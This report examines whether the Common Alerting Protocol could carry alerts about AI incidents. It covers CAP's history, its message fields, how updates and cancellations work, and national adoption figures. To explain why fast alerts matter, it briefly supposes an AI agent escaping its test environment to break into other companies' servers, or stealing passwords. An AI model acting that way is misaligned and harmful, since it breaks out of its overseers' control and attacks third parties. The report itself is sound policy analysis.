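# The Common Alerting Protocol as a format for AI incident alerts

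## What the Common Alerting Protocol is and what an AI incident alert would need

The Common Alerting Protocol (CAP) is an open format for emergency alerts. A CAP message is a short file in XML, a text format that labels each item of data with a tag. It can include what is happening, where, how soon, how bad it is, how sure the sender is, and what to do. The format works for all hazards and over any channel, so one message can set off a siren, appear as a caption on television and reach a mobile phone. OASIS, a non-profit consortium that develops open data standards, owns the specification and published the current version, CAP 1.2, in 2010. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, has also adopted it. *The Common Alerting Protocol (CAP)*, a page by the UN disaster risk office (UNDRR), lists weather, earthquakes, tsunamis, volcanoes,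 public health crises and power outages among the emergencies that CAP covers.

AI incidents are a newer candidate for Common Alerting Protocol alerts. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes or nearly causes harm. Some of these events move quickly, and a notice in the first hours can limit the damage. For example, if an AI agent left its test environment and started breaking into other companies' servers, an early notice could give those companies and the agent's host time to act.

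Governments discussed such notices in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* reported that, before a summit in September, American and Chinese negotiators proposed a notification system for AI events that involve national security. Either country could use it to tell the other that an autonomous system had done something that could look like an attack. On 3 October, The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China* (2026) reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was proposing a communication workflow between the two countries, on the assumption that Beijing would agree. Any such channel needs an agreed message format, and CAP is an obvious one to examine.

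### One message for every siren, station and phone

CAP grew out of disasters in which officials issued a warning but the people in danger never received it. *Effective Disaster Warnings* (2000), a report by a working group of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates US science policy, described three of them. In March 1994, a tornado killed 20 worshippers at a church in northern Alabama. A warning had gone out over the electronic media 12 minutes earlier, but nobody in or near the church received it. In February 1998, tornadoes killed 42 people overnight in east central Florida. The National Weather Service had issued 14 warnings, but people were asleep and did not own radios that turn on automatically for an alert. Three months later, a storm killed six people in Spencer, South Dakota, where the sirens did not sound because the storm had cut the power.

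No single channel would have reached all of these people, so the working group recommended sending warnings through as many channels as practicable. That was laborious in 2000, because each channel took its input in its own way. The Emergency Alert System, which interrupts radio and television programmes, needed a packet of digital codes and a spoken message of up to two minutes. Many other arrangements consisted of officials contacting particular people by telephone, fax, e-mail or pager. *The CAP* (2003), an explainer from the project's early days, called American warning systems "a chaotic patchwork of technologies and procedures" and complained that there was not even a mechanism for coordinating them.

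Ten agencies that each feed twenty delivery systems need up to 200 separate interfaces. If they all share one format, they need only thirty, because each agency needs one interface to write the format and each delivery system needs one to read it. The council's third recommendation called for a standard method of this kind to collect all types of warnings and pass them automatically into many dissemination systems. Years later, Peter Ward, the seismologist who chaired the working group, wrote in Teton Tectonics' *Public Warning* that an efficient and secure way for all authorized officials to enter warnings was still missing. He estimated that a basic national installation would cost less than $10 million.

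The working group also found that American agencies used incompatible terms to rate danger. The Weather Service had watches, warnings and advisories, while the Geological Survey had colours and numbered levels for volcanoes. A single word such as "watch" combines how soon an event will come, how severe it will be and how likely it is. The group suggested that a noun with several adjectives might work better, and asked that every complete warning give the event's place, imminence, severity and probability. CAP likewise requires separate ratings for urgency, severity and certainty.

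### From working group to international standard

In 2001, more than 130 emergency managers and technologists formed an ad hoc international working group that started from the council's recommendations. Members of an e-mail forum on emergency management had already discussed a "Common Alerting Protocol" repeatedly during the 1990s. Botterell, who initiated the project, writes in the 2006 conference paper *The Common Alerting Protocol* that the group based its first draft on its members' experience and one chapter of the council's report. That chapter lists 22 items that a universal digital warning may need, including an expiry time, the probability of the event, a proposed protective action and text in other languages.

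The group revised the draft through field trials in Virginia and California during 2002 and 2003. The Partnership for Public Warning, a US non-profit, then sponsored its submission to OASIS. Botterell credits the result to the volunteer methods of open-source software. Several members were current or former officials who had tried and failed to fix warning problems through official routes.

OASIS adopted CAP 1.0 in April 2004 and version 1.1, which included user-requested changes, in October 2005. OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010) describes itself as a minor release. It resolved issues from a 2008 call for comments and incorporated lessons from the first CAP profiles, the sets of extra rules that narrow CAP's use in one country or sector. OASIS (2010) announced support for digital signatures as an improvement in the new version, although Botterell had described how to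 sign CAP messages four years earlier. The basic design has therefore been stable for two decades. This helps anyone who must build a system that other governments can read, but it also means that nobody designed CAP's fields with AI in mind.

ITU approved Recommendation X.1303 on 13 September 2007, and its *Common alerting protocol (CAP 1.1)* (2007) describes the text as technically equivalent to the OASIS CAP 1.1 standard. Recommendation X.1303bis followed on 1 March 2014, and ITU's *Common alerting protocol (CAP 1.2)* (2014) covers the current version. Both recommendations also define CAP in ASN.1, a notation that describes a message's content separately from its encoding. This permits a binary form that is more compact than XML, which labels every item in plain text. A sender on a slow or low-bandwidth link can transmit the binary form, and the receiver can convert it back to XML without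 losing any information.

ITU's adoption of CAP does not oblige any country to use it. ITU explains that recommendations from its standardization sector are not mandatory until national laws adopt them. X.1303 often uses the word "shall", but ITU notes at the front that this wording sets the conditions for complying and does not require anyone to comply. A government that proposes CAP to another country for AI incident alerts can cite it as a neutral international standard that neither side owns. The other country has no duty to accept CAP messages, about AI or anything else, unless its own rules create one.

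### Alerts, reports and public warnings

OASIS uses "warning", "alert" and "notification" interchangeably in the CAP standard, and Botterell knew of no general convention for telling them apart. This does little harm for natural hazards, but it causes confusion for AI incidents because most of the rules in force or in draft concern reports, which serve a different purpose from alerts.

| Message | Reader | Deadline | Purpose |
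|---|---|---|---|
| AI incident alert | Organizations that can still limit the harm, such as targeted companies, hosting providers, security agencies or another government | Minutes to hours after detection, while facts are incomplete | Action now |
| Incident report | A regulator, an incident database or an industry exchange | Days to months | Oversight and learning |
| Public warning | Everybody in the threatened area | In time for people to protect themselves, often minutes | Personal safety |

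A single incident can call for both an alert and several reports, as an August 2026 draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) shows. SAFE is a proposal by a working group of the Open Secure AI Alliance, of which the Linux Foundation is a lead member. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would notify affected organizations as soon as possible, send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish preliminary findings within 30 days where appropriate, and give an update on repairs within 90 days. Of these steps, only the notice to affected organizations is an alert. Cybersecurity Dive reports that members would also have 72 hours to tell customers of a credible data exposure. By contrast, CAP's two highest levels of urgency call for action immediately or within the hour.

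Official deadlines are similar. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) summarizes the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. These periods give a company time to establish what happened, but another operator with the same vulnerable system would want to know the same day, even if the message were partly guesswork.

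Reports and alerts also differ in content. An alert has to consist of things that somebody can know or estimate within the first hour. OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out 29 criteria for reports, meant to help policymakers identify high-risk systems and assess the effects of AI on people and the planet. That is not many more than the council's 22 items for a warning, so the two differ little in length. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides for a workshop at the US standards institute, also separates reporting to a designated authority from response.

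An AI incident alert sent using CAP need not go to every phone in a city, because a sender can restrict a message to named recipients. IETF's *Non-interactive Emergency Calls* (2020), an internet standards document on automated emergency messages, describes CAP as mainly a way to carry alerts between authorities and from authorities to the public. Most AI incident alerts would belong in the restricted class. If an agent has stolen a company's passwords, for example, the system administrators need to act, but people living nearby do not. Restricting alerts also matters because, according to the council's review of research on warnings, people who receive warnings of events that do not affect them tend to ignore later ones, and some disable the device.

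### What an alert format must do

The first requirement is speed, which depends on the format as much as on the writer. The council advised that a warning message should preferably take less than a minute to deliver, put the most important information first and avoid technical language. A template with few compulsory entries helps because a duty officer can send what is known and add the rest later. The format should also be machine-readable. The council noted that responses to short-notice warnings work especially well when computers carry them out automatically, for instance by shutting down pipelines or transport. A hosting company could in principle suspend an account automatically, though it would first want strong proof of who sent the alert.

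An AI incident alert needs a separate rating for certainty. Botterell describes two habits that ruin early warnings. People in authority tend to claim more certainty than the facts justify, and when a system lets them choose only between alarm and silence, they withhold the warning until they have more information, by which time it may be too late. Both habits are likely in an AI incident, where the first signs may be odd network traffic and nobody yet knows whether a person or a model is behind it. A separate rating lets an officer label a threat "severe, but only possible". It does not remove the reluctance to admit doubt, which Botterell expected to take a great deal of research and education to overcome.

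An alert must also make clear who should act and how. A flood threatens people near the river, so CAP's preferred way to describe an alert's targets is as shapes on a map. AI incidents often affect groups that a map may not help identify, such as the customers of one provider, the users of one software package, or the holders of one set of credentials. This is probably where CAP fits AI incidents worst, and an AI incident alert would have to name its audience and the required action in words or codes.

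Recipients must be able to check who sent an alert, because a forged one could itself be an attack, for example by persuading a cloud provider to cut off a hospital's systems. OASIS listed credible end-to-end authentication among the requirements for CAP's design. A digital signature can show that a message comes from the holder of a given key and that nobody has altered it on the way, but no format can establish whether the holder was entitled to issue the alert. The council observed in 2000 that government agencies issue all official warnings in the United States and that liability makes it problematic for private bodies to originate them. The first to notice an AI incident may well be the developer or the company under attack, so somebody must decide whether they may send alerts themselves or must go through an agency.

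Finally, the sender must be able to cancel an alert. Messages written in the first hour will sometimes be wrong, and officers who cannot correct an error will wait too long before they send anything. In one of the scenarios behind CAP's design, officials cancel a false alarm with a message that refers directly to the mistaken one. Telephone systems that are still dialling stop, broadcasters transmit the cancellation, and highway signs return to normal. If an AI alert had led companies to block an account or disconnect a service, the correction would need to refer to the original in the same way, so that each recipient knew what to undo.

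There is some precedent for using CAP for digital incidents. The council's report counted computer viruses among the man-made disasters for which rapid notification matters as much as for natural ones. By 2005 a web-monitoring firm was using CAP messages to tell subscribers that their servers had failed, which surprised many of the format's designers. Work on AI incidents has so far focused on reporting and escalation instead. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting* (2026), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, specifies a reporting framework. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) address the decision to involve other countries, for which they found no operational criteria. Searches of the web, the news and research preprints up to early October 2026 found no published proposal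 to carry AI incident alerts in CAP. The mapping of AI events onto CAP fields in the following sections is therefore this report's own analysis, and no alerting authority has endorsed it.

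## How a CAP message is built

A CAP message consists of up to four kinds of nested block. The outer `alert` block identifies the message, its sender and its purpose. It usually contains at least one `info` block, with a description of the event and advice to recipients. An `info` block can contain `area` blocks, which define the places affected, and `resource` blocks, which point to files such as a map or a recording. OASIS requires only a few fields in each block.

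| Block | Required fields | Optional fields |
|---|---|---|
| `alert` | identifier, sender, sent, status, msgType, scope | source, restriction, addresses, code, note, references, incidents |
| `info` | category, event, urgency, severity, certainty | language, responseType, audience, eventCode, effective, onset, expires, senderName, headline, description, instruction, web, contact, parameter |
| `resource` | resourceDesc, mimeType | size, uri, derefUri, digest |
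| `area` | areaDesc | polygon, circle, geocode, altitude, ceiling |

A first alert with one info block can therefore be valid with eleven entries. It needs no area block, so the sender of an alert about stolen passwords does not have to invent a location.

However, a message with only the required fields contains too little for most purposes. The headline, description and instruction are all optional, so a message can meet the standard without telling anyone what to do. *Common Policies and Practices (Version 0.3)*, a guide to how Google, the Red Cross federation, the European weather service MeteoAlarm and others handle CAP alerts, says Google also requires a description, an area, an expiry time and a web link. OASIS's *High Level CAP Issues Tracker* (2015) lists a proposal to make the headline and description compulsory, but the subcommittee in charge of CAP first wanted to settle how cancellations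 should work.

### The envelope

Three of the envelope's required fields together uniquely identify each message. The sender assigns the `identifier`, which can be any number or string without spaces, commas or certain special characters. The `sender` value must be unique worldwide, and can include an internet domain to make it so. The `sent` field gives the time of origin and its offset from Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). The other three required fields take fixed codes, so a computer can sort messages without interpreting prose.

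| Field | Code | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `status` | Actual | A real message, for all targeted recipients to act on |
| | Exercise | Only the designated participants in an exercise should act |
| | System | Supports the internal functions of the alert network |
| | Test | A technical test, which all recipients should disregard |
| | Draft | A template or draft, not for action in its present form |
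| `msgType` | Alert | First information that needs recipients' attention |
| | Update | Replaces the earlier messages listed in `references` |
| | Cancel | Withdraws the earlier messages listed in `references` |
| | Ack | Confirms that a recipient has received and accepted a message |
| | Error | Rejects a message |
| `scope` | Public | For anyone |
| | Restricted | Only for users with a known operational need |
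| | Private | Only for the addresses listed in the message |

A program that acts on alerts automatically has to check these codes first. One of the design principles ITU lists is that a single schema should serve every type of message, in drills and technical tests as well as real emergencies, so a drill may differ from a real alert by only one word. The services covered by *Common Policies and Practices* pass on valid test and exercise messages, so a receiver cannot rely on them being filtered out upstream. If a hosting company's software ignored `status`, an exercise could lead it to suspend real accounts.

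Programs also have to check the version, which the opening tag identifies. ITU warns that the XML schemas of CAP 1.1 and 1.2 are incompatible, and senders still use both.

### The description of the event

OASIS's sample warning for an invented thunderstorm shows what goes into an info block. Radar detects a severe storm 18 miles south-east of Kirkwood, California, at 2:54 pm, and the Weather Service sends an alert three minutes later. The category is meteorological, the event is "SEVERE THUNDERSTORM", and the response code means people should take shelter. The three ratings are immediate (people should act now), severe (the threat to life or property is significant) and observed (the storm is already there). The description gives the storm's position, direction and speed, and the instruction is to stay under solid cover until the storm passes. A four-cornered polygon and the codes of three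 counties mark the area. The warning expires at 4 pm.

Most of the text is up to the sender. *Anatomy of a CAP Alert Message*, a training sheet from the World Meteorological Organization, advises senders to put who, what, when and where in the description, and to use the instruction to explain how and why to take protective action. The headline needs particular care because some devices display nothing else. OASIS suggests limiting it to about 160 characters, and its subcommittee later preferred 140.

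CAP has no official list of events. The `event` field accepts any text, and senders can define their own names and values in `eventCode` and `parameter`. OASIS's sample earthquake report, for example, uses parameters for magnitude and depth. An AI incident alert could use parameters for a model's name or a software package's version, but a receiving program could interpret them only if the sender and receiver had agreed on the labels. The subcommittee rejected a proposal to make event codes compulsory because it thought a global list would be very difficult to maintain.

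Resource blocks should contain nothing essential. OASIS's *Example Practices* (2013) notes that a receiver generally has to fetch the linked file separately, and advises senders to make the message complete and actionable without it. An AI incident alert could usefully link to a long list of hostile network addresses, but the most important addresses would belong in the text.

### From first warning to final message

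OASIS's samples are all single messages, so a real event is a better guide to how a series works. At 08:58 UTC on 5 January 2013, a magnitude 7.5 earthquake struck off south-eastern Alaska. West Coast/Alaska Tsunami Warning Center's *Tsunami Message Number 1* (2013) followed less than three minutes later. The centre sent three more messages, all with the message type Update:

| Sent (UTC) | Event | Response | Urgency, severity, certainty | Earlier messages listed |
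|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:30 | Tsunami Warning | Prepare | Immediate, Extreme, Likely | First |
| 10:17 | Tsunami Cancellation | None | Past, Unknown, Unlikely | First and second |
| 10:58 | Tsunami Cancellation | None | Past, Unknown, Unlikely | First, second and third |

The `references` field links the messages in such a series. When the West Coast/Alaska Tsunami Warning Center (2013) updated its warning at 09:30, it gave the sender, identifier and time of the 09:01 message, separated by commas. Its last message listed all three earlier ones, in line with OASIS's advice to refer to every earlier message about the event that has not expired. A recipient who had missed the 09:30 update could still tell that the last message replaced the original warning.

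An update replaces the earlier messages in full, so the sender has to repeat everything that still holds, including the area. Suppose a sender issues an AI incident alert telling companies to block an account, and an hour later sends an update that lists only a second account. A recipient could reasonably conclude that the first account was safe again.

The sender should also leave the old message unchanged. Google's *Event changes or expiration* tells publishers to issue a new message for every change and to remove superseded messages from their feed only after 24 to 48 hours. Google requires at least one reference in every update or cancellation, but the CAP schema does not, so a Cancel message that doesn't identify what it cancels still passes validation.

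A separate field, `incidents`, groups messages without replacing any of them. The tsunami updates all have the value "mg5a94", the centre's own number for the event. OASIS suggests a common value when several authorities issue overlapping alerts, so that recipients can recognize the duplication. This would help if an AI developer, a cloud provider and two national agencies each saw a different part of the same incident. They would first have to agree on who assigns the value, and CAP has no procedure for that. In 2014 the subcommittee also decided to remove `incidents` from the next version and to look at another way of linking related alerts. Version 1.2 is still current and the field still works, but it would be unwise for a new system to depend on it.

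### Cancel and AllClear

*Common Policies and Practices* reserves the message type Cancel for alerts sent in error. To announce that an emergency is over, it recommends an Update with the response type AllClear. The West Coast/Alaska Tsunami Warning Center was therefore correct not to use Cancel after the danger had passed, even though it named its event "Tsunami Cancellation". *EMERGENCY 31*, an entry in OASIS's issue tracker, describes Cancel as "more akin to Revoke", and the subcommittee later agreed that cancelling a message meant repudiating it.

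Suppose an agency warns that an AI agent is breaking into hospital servers. If the intrusion turns out to be a security firm's authorized test, the agency should send a Cancel, and the hospitals can reconnect whatever they disconnected. If the intrusion was real and the developer has shut the agent down, the agency should send an Update with AllClear. The hospitals may still have to change their passwords and preserve evidence, and the agency can tell them so in the Update's instruction field, where OASIS provides for follow-up action.

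Senders do not always distinguish Cancel from AllClear. AllClear was not added until version 1.2, and by then some senders were already using Cancel to end alerts. Many also attach an info block to a Cancel to explain their reasons, although the subcommittee prefers the explanation to go in the envelope's `note` field. The tsunami centre used neither code in 2013. It chose the response type None and told people to stay out of the hazard zones until local officials said they could return.

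Delivery systems also differ in how they treat a Cancel. A participant in the OASIS mailing-list thread *CAP Cancel question* explains that in IPAWS, the US federal system that passes alerts to phones and broadcasters, a Cancel takes a phone alert out of service immediately. It has almost no effect on radio and television, because stations rarely repeat an alert and the Cancel does not create a new broadcast. Listeners who had heard a false alarm would need another message to learn that it was false.

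### Replies from recipients

A recipient sends an Ack to confirm that it has received and accepted a message, or an Error to reject one, with the reason in `note`. Both identify the original message in `references`, and neither needs an info block.

Public warning systems have little need for such replies. The services in *Common Policies and Practices* only republish them. The OASIS subcommittee considered removing both types on the grounds that CAP is not a channel for two-way communication, but it deferred the decision.

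Replies would be more valuable for AI incident alerts, most of which would go to a few named organizations. A government that warns another about an autonomous system out of control needs to know within minutes whether anyone has read and understood the warning. CAP has a message type for this, called Ack, but does not require the recipient to send it. The two governments would have to agree on a deadline for the Ack and on whether a duty officer must send it personally, since an automatic reply proves only that a server is running.

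### Several info blocks in one message

A sender who needs to tell people different things, or the same thing in different languages, can put several info blocks in one message. OASIS's sample alert for an abducted child has one block in English and one in Spanish. The Spanish is poor and translates the boy's red shorts as "cortocircuitos rojos" (red electrical short circuits). Environment Canada has professionals translate its English and French blocks. If the sender leaves out the language code, receivers must assume American English, so they would treat a Chinese alert without the code as American English.

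Separate blocks can also describe different bands of probability or intensity. A forecaster might rate a storm as severe and likely near the coast but moderate and possible further inland. If blocks in the same language have overlapping targets, a later block may add to an earlier one but may not override it.

Recipients who need different instructions should have their own blocks as well. In one of OASIS's scenarios, the commander at an industrial fire orders people within half a mile to evacuate, tells those downwind to shelter in place, and asks nearby pilots to stay above 2,500 feet. An AI incident alert could contain one block for the developer, another for the hosting company and a third for the companies under attack.

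Some recipients may not see all of these blocks. Alert-Hub.Org, which runs services that collect and republish CAP alerts, discourages multilingual messages because many devices process only one info block. Google instead recommends one message with a block for each language. The OASIS subcommittee considered restricting multiple blocks to translations, but kept the wider use because it helps with cases such as large moving storms. An issuer addressing several audiences in one AI incident alert should test the receivers first, or send each audience its own message and link the messages through a shared incident name.

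### When a message expires

CAP's info block has three optional time fields. `effective` is when the information takes effect, `onset` is when the event should begin, and `expires` is when the information lapses. None of them gives the expected end of the event. A flood warning can expire at noon while the water is still rising, if the agency plans to issue a new one by then. In 2015 the subcommittee recommended using a standard parameter called `eventEnd` for the expected end until a later version could include a proper field.

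If the sender sets no expiry time, each recipient decides how long the message stays valid. OASIS's practice note suggests an expiry time slightly later than the next planned update. For instance, an agency that reports on flood gauges every 30 minutes could set each message to expire after 45 minutes or more, so that slow receivers have no gap between valid messages.

Google prefers that senders end an alert by letting it expire, having told people in the description to expect this. Its second choice is an Update with AllClear, and its third is a Cancel. Expiry works well for a storm with a predictable course. It is less suitable for an AI incident, because few people could forecast when an intruder will stop, and silence might mean either that the danger has passed or that the sender has lost track of it. Short expiry times, regular updates and an explicit AllClear would reduce this ambiguity.

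A message that ends an alert also needs an expiry time later than the time it is sent. The tsunami centre's last message expires in the same second the centre sent it. *Common Policies and Practices* advises services not to disseminate any alert whose expiry time has passed, so a service that followed this strictly would never have shown people that the warning was over. Google advises setting the expiry time shortly in the future, yet it reproduces this same message as its example.

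### What CAP leaves to others

CAP does not set a threshold for issuing an alert. A sender can use it for an extreme threat or a minor one, so authorities have to write their own rules for how severe, certain or widespread an event must be.

The format also does not specify who may issue alerts. The `sender` field contains text, and OASIS acknowledges in its technical notes that there is no international agreement on a single system for identifying senders. Digital signatures are optional, and anyone can produce a valid message, including an AI company, a national agency or a hoaxer.

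Because CAP works over any channel, senders have to choose how to transmit a message. CAP also doesn't determine what people see. Developers of online services decide how to present alerts, and *Common Policies and Practices* warns that people can receive inconsistent versions of an alert about the same emergency.

CAP requires little of the software that receives messages. The software conforms if it can validate and ingest a correct message. It does not have to display the message, notify anyone or send a reply. Governments and companies that wanted to exchange AI incident alerts would have to agree on those duties separately.

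## How widely national alerting systems use CAP

Nine in ten people live in a country that publishes at least one national feed of CAP alerts. A feed is an online list that other computers check for new entries, as a podcast app checks for new episodes. Many of these feeds belong to weather services, which have no role in AI incidents, so CAP's wide adoption is less of a reason to use it for AI incident alerts.

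### What the adoption figures count

Ninety percent of the world's population lives in a country with at least one national CAP feed in operation, according to OASIS Open's announcement of the 2026 CAP Implementation Workshop, an annual meeting for people who build and run alerting systems. That share has grown from 70% in April 2021, when the Red Cross federation, ITU and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) launched the *Call to Action on Emergency Alerting*, a campaign for wider use of CAP. The announcement also gives the highest figure, 97%, but this includes the 7% in countries where a feed is still in development, so 90% is the better measure of current use.

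Both percentages count whole populations. If a country's weather service publishes storm warnings in CAP, every inhabitant is counted, including people without a phone or a radio. This is true even if the country's fire, health and police authorities have never used the format. *CAP Implementation by Country/Territory* (2023) separates operational national systems from those in progress, but none of the eight notes in its key covers which hazards a country uses CAP for.

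*Common Alerting Protocol (CAP)*, an undated flyer from Alert-Hub.Org, counts 225 feeds from 152 countries and gives the same figure of 90% of the world's population.

UNDRR reports that the CAP Editor, a free web tool from Alert-Hub.Org for writing and publishing alerts, is "initialized" for over 360 alerting authorities across 200 countries. This is weak evidence of adoption, because an authority can have an entry in the editor without ever sending an alert. Before anyone can publish, the authority's head must name the people who may log in and do so. According to the Alert-Hub.Org flyer, 49 countries use the editor operationally and publish 84 national feeds with it.

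The number of alerts varies widely between countries. The Red Cross federation's Alert Hub collects about 5 million a quarter from authorities that WMO recognizes, according to UNDRR's *Common Alerting Protocol as cornerstone for digital MHEWS* (MHEWS are multi-hazard early warning systems). Togo's weather agency issued 47 in the 18 months to July 2025. *Portfolio Highlights in 2025*, from CREWS, a fund for early warning systems in poorer countries, counts 322 alerts from Chad in 2025 and 1,105 from Africa as a whole, which is about as many as the Alert Hub collects in half an hour.

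Alert counts are a poor measure of protection, since one authority may cover a storm with a single alert while another issues one for each county. Aggregators also count differently. Eliot Christian, who heads Alert-Hub.Org and chairs the annual workshop, mentions a volunteer-run aggregator in his *Report of the 2025 CAP Implementation Workshop and Training* (2025). The aggregator's roughly 200 feeds publish about 300,000 updates a day, which would be 27 million a quarter, over five times the Red Cross figure.

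### Early Warnings for All and WMO's rules

The main international push for CAP is Early Warnings for All, which the UN Secretary-General launched in March 2022. It aims to protect everyone on Earth with an early warning system by 2027. UNDRR, WMO, ITU and the Red Cross federation lead the initiative, according to *CAP Implementation* (Grangeat, 2026), a set of slides by a disaster specialist at ITU. ITU is responsible for getting warnings to people. One intended outcome is that all countries can issue official alerts using CAP, for all hazards and over all media. The Call to Action had set the same goal for 2025, but countries did not meet it.

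Progress on warning systems as a whole is slower than the CAP figures suggest. WMO's *Early warning systems reach new heights, but critical gaps jeopardize global progress* (2025) reports that a record 119 countries have multi-hazard early warning systems, and UNDRR's *Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems 2025* (2025) puts the share at just over 60% of all countries. These figures are based on countries' own reports. Grangeat says 30% of people receive no warnings. If that figure and the 90% are both right, at least a fifth of people live in a country with a working CAP feed but still receive no warnings.

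WMO, the UN agency for weather, climate and water, has written CAP into its rules. Its congress endorsed CAP as a recommended practice in 2023, according to WMO's *The Common Alerting Protocol, Milestones of Early Warnings for All* (2025). In October 2025, an extraordinary session added a section on early warning services to WMO's Technical Regulations. *Endorsement of Early Warning Services Technical Regulations by the World Meteorological Congress* (2026), a letter to members from WMO's Secretary-General, Celeste Saulo, calls CAP an integral component of the new regulations.

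A second letter followed on 3 August. WMO (2026) opens by listing "To implement and sustain the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP)" among the actions required of members, but the body of the letter only asks them to ensure routine use of CAP "where feasible". It explains that members "shall" establish early warning services and designate official providers, but that the regulations only recommend that those providers use CAP. The letter also asks each country to nominate someone to keep its entry in the international Register of Alerting Authorities up to date, including the addresses of any CAP feeds.

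Some descriptions of the new rules are therefore too strong. *Leveraging the Common Alerting Protocol and Cell Broadcast Technology for Advancing Early Warnings for All* (Gray, Hartley and colleagues, 2025) refers to a "requirement to use CAP". It appeared on WMO's website a few days before the October session. A government that wants to justify using CAP for AI incidents can cite WMO's recommendation, but not an obligation. The new section also covers only weather, water, climate and related environmental hazards, so it gives nobody a role in AI incidents.

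### Five systems

National systems differ in who may write an alert, and this matters more for AI incidents than the number of countries with a feed.

| System | Who issues alerts | Hazards | Main channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPAWS (United States) | Federal, state, local, tribal and territorial authorities | All hazards | Phones, radio, television, weather radio |
| Alert Ready (Canada) | Federal, provincial and territorial authorities | Threats to life of many kinds | Television, radio, phones |
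| Sachet (India) | Disaster-related agencies, including the weather service | Cyclones, floods and other disasters | SMS, an app, a website and, increasingly, cell broadcast |
| IDAP (Brazil) | Federal and local civil defence authorities | Heavy rain, floods, landslides, droughts, wildfires | SMS, cell broadcast, pay TV, Google, Telegram, WhatsApp |
| MeteoAlarm (Europe) | 41 national weather and hydrological services | 14 weather and water hazards | Its own website, and services such as Google, Apple and AccuWeather |

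The American system is the most decentralized. Christian told Radio World that it combines more than 1,600 city, county and state feeds. One local user is Alert SouthBay, which serves over a million people in the South Bay of Los Angeles County. According to Christian's 2025 report, its 279 authorized senders issue alerts about fires, earthquakes, refinery explosions, chemical spills, public health emergencies and events such as the Olympics. They train to limit each message to 27 words, nine seconds of reading time and three points. For phone alerts, senders must also meet federal thresholds.

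Canada's Alert Ready has fewer issuers but covers a similarly broad range of emergencies, including terrorist threats, contaminated drinking water and failures of the 911 emergency number. The 911 alerts are a useful precedent for AI incident alerts, because the hazard is the loss of a technical service and people need to know what to do instead.

India's disaster agencies share one platform, Sachet. The National Disaster Management Authority runs it, and C-DOT, a state telecommunications research centre, built it. Gray and colleagues report that Sachet is active in all 36 states and union territories and has sent 68.99 billion text messages in more than 19 languages, including 447 million during Cyclone Michaung. These are messages to individual phones, and a single CAP alert can produce millions of them, so the totals are not comparable with the Red Cross hub's 5 million alerts.

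In Brazil, the federal government provides the national platform, IDAP, and common rules, while local officials write the alerts because they know the area. According to Christian's 2025 report, IDAP supported large evacuations without any deaths in the coastal town of Angra dos Reis in 2025. Brazil still has to extend access to all its municipalities.

MeteoAlarm, by contrast, only relays warnings written by others. It collects CAP messages from national services and passes them on to other companies, using yellow, orange and red for moderate, severe and extreme conditions. In a year, it grew from the 38 services reported in Christian's *Report of the 2024 CAP Implementation Workshop and Training* (2024) to 41. It has the widest international reach of the five but the narrowest range of hazards. An AI incident alert would fit none of its 14 hazard types, and none of its members would be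 competent to write one.

### Cell broadcast is much rarer

Cell broadcast sends one message to every compatible phone in an area, without an app or a subscription, and still works when the network is congested. A CAP message can trigger a broadcast, but a country can publish CAP alerts for years without having the technology. ITU's *Early Warnings for All* (2026), a flyer for the third quarter, says only 38 countries deploy cell broadcast. That is a quarter of the 152 countries with a CAP feed.

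ITU's own counts have varied:

| Date | Count | Countries included |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 45 | Those that "currently deploy" cell broadcast |
| October 2025 | About 45 | Those that have cell broadcast or are deploying it |
| October 2025 | 44, plus 13 in development | Those with mobile warnings by means such as cell broadcast or location-based SMS |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 37 | Those that "currently deploy" cell broadcast |
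| March 2026 | 36, plus 11 in the final stage of development | Those with a functioning cell broadcast system at the end of 2025 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 38 | Those that "currently deploy" cell broadcast |

ITU's count of countries that deploy cell broadcast fell in the autumn of 2025, from 45 in *Early Warnings for All* (2025) to 37 in the next edition of the flyer (2025), though eight countries did not switch off their systems. "Deploy" can mean either operating a system or installing one, and the later flyers probably count only working systems. *Scaling Up Cell Broadcast for Last-mile Early Warning Delivery* (Lian and Gray, 2025), a paper for the G20, includes countries that are still installing theirs. Its figure of 44 also includes location-based SMS, which sends a separate text to each phone in the area. Grangeat lists 36 working systems and 11 unfinished ones separately, and their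 total of 47 is close to the earlier totals.

Cell broadcast spreads more slowly than CAP because it needs more equipment and cooperation. A weather service can start a CAP feed with free software. For cell broadcast, each mobile operator typically needs a centre in its network that selects the right masts, and the government needs a system that checks alerts and passes them to those centres. Lian and Gray name funding and limited awareness as the main barriers in developing countries. In Europe, a 2018 directive has helped by requiring EU members to have mobile warnings by 2022, through either cell broadcast or location-based SMS.

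Low coverage would matter little for most AI incident alerts, because they would go to companies and agencies. Cell broadcast would suit these alerts badly in any case, because it keeps no record of who received a message. If an AI system endangered the public, for instance by disrupting a water treatment plant, people would need a warning about the water. The authority that already issues such warnings could send it without mentioning AI.

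### Problems with existing feeds

Karl Gutbrod, co-founder of meteoblue, a private weather service that collects CAP feeds, told the 2025 workshop that the standard is well documented but permissive. Authorities implement it in many different ways, and each difference makes extra work for receivers. According to Christian's 2025 report, Gutbrod also complained of incomplete feeds and gaps in geographical data, and asked for clearer rules. *Common Policies and Practices* contains some, but it is voluntary and Gutbrod found its use uneven.

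Some feeds are hard to access or reuse. Volker Krause helps run the FOSS Public Alert Server, a volunteer aggregator. His blog post *CAP Implementation Workshop 2025* (2025) describes feeds that block automatic access with anti-bot puzzles, with paywalls or by refusing visitors from abroad. Other feeds forbid anyone to redistribute their alerts. Feeds also go offline or change address without notice, so somebody has to watch them continuously.

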